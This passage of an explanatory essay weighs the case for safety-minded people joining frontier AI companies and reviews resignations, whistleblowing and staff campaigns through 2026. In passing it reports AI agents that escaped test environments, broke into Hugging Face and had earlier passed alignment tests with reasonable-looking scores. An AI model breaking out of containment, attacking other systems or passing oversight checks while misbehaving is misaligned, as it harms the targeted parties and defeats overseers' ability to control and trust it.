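Insiders may also be able to change what a company promises, and rivals may copy those promises. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy with influencing the later frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic will invent precautions cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which a handful of protesters could get a pledge from a food company because the change helped hens and did not cost much. He roughly estimates that companies have kept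 about half of those pledges, maybe more.

Rogero thinks no one joining now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. A new employee would have to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook, then push the whole organisation against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Many who tried this at OpenAI have left. Anthropic has also retreated from its promise to stop even if competitors continued, which supports his case.

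Carlsmith largely concedes the point about money. He lists many good things that an AI company is well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, but he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do them if that would cripple its business. That leaves insiders with influence over decisions that cost the company little or are closely balanced, and there may be many of these. For example, a tester who writes a frank report on a borderline model can affect whether the company releases it.

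### Raising the alarm

As AI companies keep more of their work secret, employees may be the only people who know that something has gone badly wrong. Rogero sympathises with the idea of joining in order to blow the whistle but doubts that it will work. Companies worried about leaks will restrict the most important information to senior staff, so a recent recruit may never see it. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because even if the law protects them from being fired, managers can move them away from sensitive research. The danger may also never become unmistakable, so a whistleblower may wait too long for clear evidence or speak up too early to convince anybody.

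Unclear evidence has already weakened one warning, the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. When it appeared, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret it according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement, and that sceptics would see people again predicting disaster without compelling evidence.

Rogero's objection about access applies less to capabilities staff, who may see more of what a company is building than its safety team does. Their warnings may also be harder to dismiss, because worrying about AI isn't their job. Coxon, who worked on training models, revealed no secret catastrophe, but public attention to AI risk surged in the days after the resignation, helped by the statements from chief executives. This doesn't show that people should take capabilities jobs to resign from them. Three years is a long time to spend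 making models better for the sake of one warning, and few resignations get such a response.

A dramatic disclosure works only once, as the objection says, but an employee at a company that tolerates criticism can raise dozens of smaller concerns. For example, the two OpenAI employees' emails, which an outsider could not have written, gave members of Congress a dated record of what executives knew.

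### Safety-washing, pay and changing beliefs

Safety-washing is when a company uses safety talk or safety staff to look responsible without changing what it builds. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) argues that a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. On this view, a researcher can do honest work and still cause harm, because the company benefits from the researcher's reputation.

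One reply is that the company would otherwise hire another safety researcher and get nearly the same benefit. Another is that AI companies have cheaper ways to win goodwill than research on human extinction, which many customers find strange. The second reply is convincing about customers but not about recruits, because some of the engineers the companies most want to hire do care about extinction and may feel more comfortable joining if people they respect already work there.

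Carlsmith tried to limit the effect by publishing his disagreements before he started. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that he would not feel obliged to defend its conduct. He also agreed with the company beforehand that he needs its approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise publish freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Most recruits have less bargaining power, and Anthropic can still advertise that he joined.

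Pay causes a different problem, because frontier AI companies give staff shares, and an employee who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release may lose money by saying so. A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable with this. An Anthropic employee answered that the shares had never noticeably affected their arguments for costly precautions, and that the people around you distort your views far more. Someone else objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. All three claims may be true. As a precaution, Carlsmith arranges his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value.

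People who work among colleagues who believe in the company can also change their views without hearing a good argument for doing so. Chughtai warns that this may happen too slowly to notice, though he adds that the new views might be closer to the truth. Learning something and giving in to one's surroundings can feel the same. Carlsmith published his main views on AI before he joined, so he and his readers can at least see what has changed. He won't promise to keep those views, because that would mean deciding in advance not to learn from his colleagues.

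A persuasive newcomer may also make colleagues more worried about AI. But one person joining thousands should expect their own views to change more than the company's.

### Putting numbers on the choice

These arguments fit into one formula for the net effect of taking a job:

**Net effect = (safety added − safety the replacement would add) − (acceleration added − acceleration the replacement would add) − good the person would do elsewhere**

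"Acceleration" here means the harm done by bringing dangerous AI closer. All the terms must use the same unit, such as the change in the chance of catastrophe. Even tiny changes matter because the stakes are so large. A change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of human extinction changes the expected number of deaths among today's roughly eight billion people by 800,000.

The numbers below are invented.

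| | Safety researcher | Capabilities engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added | 10 | 2 |
| Safety the replacement would add | 7 | 0 |
| Acceleration added | 4 | 12 |
| Acceleration the replacement would add | 3 | 10 |
| Good done elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect | (10 − 7) − (4 − 3) − 1 = **+1** | (2 − 0) − (12 − 10) − 1 = **−1** |

With these numbers the researcher should join and the engineer should not, but small changes reverse both answers. The researcher's total falls to −1 if the runner-up for the safety post would add 9 points of safety instead of 7, or if the researcher could do 3 points of good at a group such as METR. Safety-washing can have the same effect. The total is also −1 if the researcher's reputation attracts another strong engineer, raising acceleration from 4 to 6, while the little-known runner-up would attract nobody.

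The engineer's answer changes if the runner-up is equally skilled but unconcerned about safety. Acceleration is then 12 no matter who takes the job, and the total rises to +1. This is the commenter's argument for taking capabilities jobs, and it holds only if the runner-up is almost exactly as skilled.

If talent is so scarce that either job would otherwise stay empty, both replacement figures are zero, so the researcher's total rises to +5 and the engineer's falls to −11. People therefore can't consistently say that safety researchers are hard to replace and engineers are easy to replace, unless they have evidence that the two job markets differ.

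An even larger disagreement is whether the engineer does harm by accelerating AI at a particular company. Someone who trusts Anthropic may think the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful rivals. The engineer's acceleration then counts as a benefit, and the total becomes +3 with a replacement and +13 without one. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He notes that this comparison is fair only if it includes what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

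The formula omits the work the runner-up will do elsewhere, and any good they do there counts in favour of taking the post. It also omits the belief some people hold that it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if the total is positive.

### Which role, which company and how senior

80,000 Hours considers some jobs at frontier AI companies among the most useful in the world, including safety research, designing the rules for releasing models, and protecting models from theft. It advises against most others, including sales, fundraising, communications and building larger models, because they mainly help the company grow and move faster. It makes an exception for applicants who have great confidence in the company's leaders.

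80,000 Hours has made its advice more cautious since the guide first appeared. In 2023 it wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. The guide's last substantial update, in August 2024, added warnings about OpenAI, where the directors had failed to remove Altman and several safety staff had resigned. That update predates Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop development even if competitors continued, and the events at OpenAI in 2026. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder.

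Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours' practice was looser than its advice. Its job board listed commercial and engineering jobs at AI companies under a heading about solving the world's most pressing problems, and linked straight to the applications without a warning. Ellen says that 80,000 Hours removed one listing and kept the rest. The organisation replied that some non-safety jobs could be the best next step for some of its readers.

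Job titles can mislead, and roles change. The guide reports that some companies have encouraged applicants for safety posts to try other roles, and it advises employees to act if their work drifts in a harmful direction. It also recommends keeping friends outside the company and being financially ready to quit. The 2023 version suggested saving six to twelve months of expenses.

Choosing a company is harder. 80,000 Hours recommends one that acknowledges the danger and has a team working on it, whereas Shlegeris's argument implies that a worried person may be most useful where almost nobody else is worried. It partly depends on the job. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model does good even at a reckless company, perhaps more than at a careful one, while a press officer at a reckless company helps make its behaviour look respectable. Safety researchers fall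 in between, and should ask whether the company will publish their results, because published work can help at other companies too. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, counted Anthropic's willingness to publish safety research in its favour, but also advised people to "never trust a company completely."

Both the benefits and the risks of joining grow with seniority. A junior employee has little effect on the company, good or bad, and mostly gains skills, contacts and a reputation that may be useful later. Rogero considers these benefits a poor reason to join, because anyone who can get such a job could probably do useful research elsewhere. A senior employee can see more, object more effectively and perhaps stop a launch. But the company also gains more from employing someone well known, and the employee may have millions of dollars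 in shares to lose.

### If the danger is overstated

All of this assumes that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Some experts think the fear is exaggerated, and they can point to earlier alarms. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, because it feared misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company later suggested those fears had proved overblown. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting history. A precaution can be reasonable given what was known at the time even if nothing bad happens afterwards, so GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether people are wrong to worry now.

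Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can treat a job at an AI company much like any other technology job. Faster progress would count in favour of a capabilities job because it would bring medical and economic benefits sooner. Ordinary objections would still matter even if extinction were impossible. Ellen, for example, also accuses AI companies of copying authors' work without consent and exploiting low-paid workers.

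A safety job at an AI company is less attractive to someone who thinks the danger is real but ten times smaller than most worried researchers believe. In the invented example, the researcher's work at the company was worth 2 points before subtracting the good they could have done elsewhere. If the danger is a tenth as large, that work is worth 0.2 points. If the alternative was also AI safety work, its value shrinks in the same proportion, and joining the company is still slightly better. But if the alternative was preventing malaria, it is still worth 1 point, and the researcher should turn the company down.

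## What have individual critics changed by staying or by resigning?

In May 2024, OpenAI stopped threatening to take back former employees' shares after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign its exit agreement and Vox published the documents behind it. This is the clearest change that a departing employee has forced on an AI company. Most researchers who have resigned over safety wanted a much larger change, a slower and more careful approach to building powerful AI, and their effect is harder to trace.

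### The exit that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped lead the work on the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. After a dispute with the company's executives, he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They hoped that a company with higher safety standards could compete with the leading AI developers and lead them to copy those standards. Amodei has called this a "race to the top".

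Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

The founders also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Nolan reported that by September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect better models, and each new model gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. Some critics add that the founders had sped up the race before they left. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei urged OpenAI to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. In 2020, members of the group also published "scaling laws", which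 showed competitors how predictably a model improves with more data and computing power.

In the founders' defence, ChatGPT came out almost two years after they left, so OpenAI was able to start a race without them. But ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, and OpenAI released it after losing many of the people most likely to object. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved if the founders had stayed. The extra competitor is a definite drawback, while the benefit of the copied frameworks shrank when several companies, including Anthropic, loosened theirs.

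### From Hinton to Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had believed that AI with general abilities was decades away but had changed his mind, and he has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hinton said that Google had acted responsibly, so his departure put little pressure on the company.

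Hinton's resignation from Google made the warning more respectable. Four weeks later he, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, might have collected most of those names without him.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was also one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Both men resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote a friendly farewell and expressed confidence in the company, while Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

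OpenAI dissolved their team within days. Less than two weeks after Leike's post, its board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman until that September. The criticism may have hastened this, but OpenAI was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements that month and had begun training a new flagship model. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. As in 2021, the departure of senior people who had worried about OpenAI's course led to a new competitor.

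Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and he planned to take up writing and poetry. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* quotes his complaint that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma did not name a decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so the company had little to respond to. That same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if competitors did not.

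### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with a background in mathematics, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He explained why in seven posts on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic.

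Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and designs its own successors. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, but they thought they had to build superintelligence first because no competitor would act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to make.

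Fortune's AI reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsure what to do next" (Fortune, 2026). Coxon did make some suggestions. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also asked researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions". But these were tasks for governments, companies and specialists, and an alarmed reader who didn't work in AI could do little with them.

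According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He kept shares in OpenAI, so his finances still depended partly on the industry he was criticising. A ban on better models would probably reduce the value of those shares, which is some reason to think he meant what he wrote.

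In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, his objection to Anthropic was that it had decided to race at all. He had no broken rule or hidden test result to report. He did describe a mood of "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which outsiders rarely see and which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

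### Hubinger's reply

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

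Other Anthropic staff agreed. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said researchers had no reliable way to align models, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Anthropic made no immediate statement, but Amodei later answered Coxon in public.

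These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, because several of those people confirmed under their own names that they do. They are much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger knows more than almost anyone about how well Anthropic can align its models, but he and Coxon worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

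Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgment about something that has never happened. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the chance far lower, some at effectively zero. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's similar figure for a single decade is considerably more alarming.

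Hubinger's post may have mattered more because he still worked at Anthropic. Critics can accuse a former employee of bitterness, and Coxon had been there only four months. Newport pointed out in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former employees had made such claims before, including one who was certain in 2023 that OpenAI was months away from runaway self-improvement. He found the replies from current staff more shocking, and he called them a threat in his title because the people who wrote them were going back to work on the same technology.

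### What lawmakers did

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, asked for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

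Other officials were unmoved. One senior House Democrat, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee, because their own staff would then not have to learn about AI. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as part of a recurring panic about data centres. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

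Lawmakers had also started some of this work before Coxon resigned. Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in gave Congress another reason to act. Senators from both parties were demanding information about it from OpenAI that same week, according to ABC News's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

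Coxon's most likely contribution was to bring in politicians who had rarely taken part in the AI debate. BNN Bloomberg reported a broader reaction than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who do not often argue forcefully about AI.

Coxon also testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear and had urged whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI bills. All 51 members were invited to the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022. Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore",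 a claim that could be verified.

Kokotajlo testified under subpoena that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests beforehand (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. A city council has little power over how companies in California train their models, but it could make the companies answer questions in public while Congress was deciding what to do.

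### Why this warning travelled further

By 10 September, X had counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about one million in its first 48 hours. These figures overstate the number of people reached, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen. Seniority cannot explain the large gap, since Leike and Sharma had both led teams and Coxon was less prominent than either.

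Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres, where AI is trained and run. Opinion was evenly split until February and March 2026, when a majority came to oppose them. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. People angry about their electricity bills have a reason to share a post that accuses AI companies of recklessness, even if they have never thought about extinction.

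The timing fits Hinton and Leike well, since they spoke before data centres were a political issue, but it fits Sharma less well because he resigned just as opinion was turning. Polls about electricity and local building also don't measure fear of losing control of AI.

Another explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When somebody describes a danger vividly and others repeat it, each repetition makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable. People who have no view may reasonably assume that so many others know something. Some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous, so agreement can look much wider than it is.

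A small early advantage may decide which message starts a cascade. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download unknown songs from a website. Some participants, split into eight separate groups, could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular when people could see the counts, and the same song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another. The best songs rarely failed, though, and the worst rarely succeeded. Coxon's post may likewise have attracted a few influential readers in its first hour when an equally good post did not.

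The posts were not equally good, however. Coxon made a blunt accusation against two named companies, whereas Sharma wrote about many crises. Coxon also wrote after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked another company, and a senior colleague endorsed him within a day. These differences probably account for much of the gap, although we cannot tell from a single viral post how much each contributed. The data-centre backlash and a cascade could also both have played a part, since a hostile audience makes a cascade easier to start.

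None of this helps to establish whether Coxon was right. The number of views his warning received would be evidence for his claim only if true warnings spread much better than false ones. Kuran and Sunstein's theory gives no reason to expect that, since a cascade can amplify either. Coxon's warning received 150 times as many views as Sharma's, but that difference doesn't measure their relative credibility. Judging the danger requires evidence about the models, such as how they behaved at Hugging Face and how well current methods can control them.

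### What critics changed by staying

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which is the best example of a successful objection from inside. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may be another. Both companies also paused some of their training while they investigated the summer's break-ins. Nolan links these pauses partly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for ways to slow development down. But a model breaking into another company would give managers a strong reason to pause even without the letter.

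People who stayed have also published warnings. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for every company. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki can argue that OpenAI should not slow down alone, but his case shows that a company can employ a prominent critic of the race while continuing to take part in it.

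Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to change a contract that Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. By his account, it placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, "who never finished evaluating it", Turner told the New York City Council, and Google signed in the meantime. Turner left in June 2026. He had taken a specific proposal to the right person, as advice on speaking up usually recommends, but still failed, perhaps because nobody had to answer him before the signing.

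In these few cases, objections did better when test results supported them and when the company could tolerate a delay, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about security were asking for a delay, and Turner was asking Google to risk a government contract.

### Counting quiet successes

Successful objections are hard to see from outside. If an engineer persuades a manager to fix a model before it causes an incident, journalists have no incident to report. Confidentiality agreements may stop the engineer from describing what happened, and the manager may remember the fix as their own idea. Public resignations also give a distorted picture, because people whose objections succeed have less reason to resign. But employees who stay want to believe that they are useful, and nobody can easily check the successes they claim in private.

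Comparing launches that drew objections with launches that didn't can also mislead. In an invented example, a company prepares 40 models for release, and staff object to 10 of them. The company delays 6 of those 10 (60%) and 3 of the other 30 (10%). If it had delayed the 10 models at the same 10% rate as the others, it would have delayed only 1, so the objections seem to have caused 5 extra delays. But staff objected to the models with the worst test results. If those results alone would have persuaded managers to delay 5 of the 10, the objections caused only 1 delay.

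The same comparison can also miss real influence. If staff object early and engineers fix the problem before the planned date, the company delays nothing and the objection looks like a failure.

A fair count of the changes critics have caused would start from a dated list of every serious objection, including those that managers rejected. For each one, an investigator would need to know what the company had planned to do before it, what the tests showed, what the company did afterwards and whether it later reversed the change. Comparing similar models that drew different reactions from staff would help separate the effect of an objection from the effect of a bad test result.

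Any count of what critics changed by staying would also have to include what they built while they were there. Coxon told the New York City Council that he was trying to "automate" himself towards the end of his time at Anthropic, which is close to the AI self-improvement he warned about.

For now, only the companies could assemble such a list. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires should supply part of it, but they leave out arguments that staff settle in meetings, where objections may be most likely to succeed. The law also does not require companies to publish the reports.

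## What can employees win when they act together?

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days. No researcher who objected or resigned alone has changed an AI company's course so quickly. Other large campaigns by AI staff, over military contracts and the speed of AI development, have won less or made gains that did not last.

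### Where the power comes from, and what weakens it

A company can replace one unhappy engineer but cannot quickly replace most of its research staff, because few people know how to train a frontier model and competitors want to hire them too. Managers also have reason to believe a threat to leave when the people making it could quickly find work at a competitor.

The hard part is getting employees to act at the same time. An engineer who would be one of 500 signatories may refuse to be one of five, since a company can easily dismiss five people. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. A public list of names helps because people can see how many colleagues would share the risk.

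Owning shares gives staff a reason not to press a demand, because they lose money if it hurts the business. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, which may eventually weaken this deterrent, because staff who have sold their shares have less money at risk when they object.

AI systems may also take over the work that staff threaten to withhold. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The people who choose the experiments and judge the results may have more power than before, at least for a while. But thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to use it soon.

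Safety campaigns are also weaker because moving to a competitor, which is a good way to punish a company for low pay or a bad boss, doesn't work as well when staff want the whole industry to slow down. The competitor is also racing to build AI, so their move may do little more than change who builds the next model.

### Four campaigns

| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | Management's response | Result by December 2026 |
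|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google (2018) | Leave a Pentagon programme and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | Let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter (2023) | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 | The directors gave way within days | Altman still runs the company |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI (February 2026) | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Nearly 1,000 | Both companies made agreements with the Pentagon | OpenAI says it kept limits; a former Google researcher says Google did not |
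| "Pacing the Frontier", several companies (July 2026) | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,134 at launch, over 1,300 within days | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No known federal commitment to build the tools |

Project Maven used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles, but did not give up military work altogether. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the company said it would not develop technologies designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms.

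This was a real victory, but Google gave up little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, far less than losing machine-learning researchers would have cost. The protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's, because Palantir and other companies carried on the work.

Google employees won a policy in 2018, but managers could rewrite it without asking them. In February 2025 the company removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then Google's competitors were selling AI to the military. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs two years earlier, which probably made its staff feel easier to replace.

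OpenAI's staff could make a much stronger threat in 2023. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire all of them, so they could leave together and continue the same work under Altman. Investors were also preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Owning shares usually discourages employees from protesting, but here it gave them a reason to join in. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that staff had been told the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Many employees may therefore have signed as much out of fear of a collapse as out of support for him.

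The 2026 campaign over military AI began when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to permit uses the company had ruled out. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The number rose to nearly 1,000 after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The signatories argued that officials were using each company's fear that a competitor would give in, and that this could work only while employees were unsure what people at the other companies thought.

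Knowing where their colleagues stood did not give employees control over the contracts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and said that it kept limits on both uses, though critics doubted that the wording was strong enough. Google also signed the contract that Alex Turner had tried to change from inside the company. By his account, that contract had no such limits. The letter's signatories had not threatened to leave if their employers signed.

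### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The July 2026 campaign drew far more senior people. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a three-paragraph statement about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. The signatories warn that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need time to respond, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of this research.

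This request doesn't require anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote explicitly that it was not a call to stop. Some headlines suggested otherwise, including Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, although the article itself described the request correctly. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress faster than it was that summer.

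The statement does not specify the tools. A slowdown would need a way to check that companies complied, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that applied to all of them at once. Other proposals circulated in the following weeks. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, discusses a minimum share of computing power for safety work and a rule that companies must make a safety case before they proceed. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested an industry agreement with a narrow exemption from competition law that would let companies coordinate delays and pay for outside checks.

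The 1,134 names listed at launch included staff of both large companies and smaller ones such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded 1,324 names by 2 August. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao) and Google's head of AI safety (Anca Dragan). Few if any xAI employees appear to have signed.

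A modest share of each company's staff signed. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the launch, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These figures are rough, and an unusually large share of the best-known researchers signed. By comparison, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees had signed the letter to bring back Altman.

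The wording attracted people who disagreed about what should happen next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had conceded too much to reach agreement. He argued that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin a joint statement by saying that it could bring better commutes. But he welcomed their frankness about automated research. thezvi would also have preferred stronger language, but thought that many people would not have signed a request to be able to "stop".

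### The objections

Many critics thought that people who build AI should not ask the government to make them slow down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking officials to stop the work they were doing, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). This complaint is fairer when made about Amodei, who can delay a model, than about a junior engineer, who can only quit. But even Amodei can't do what the statement describes, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned that obstacle when he signed.

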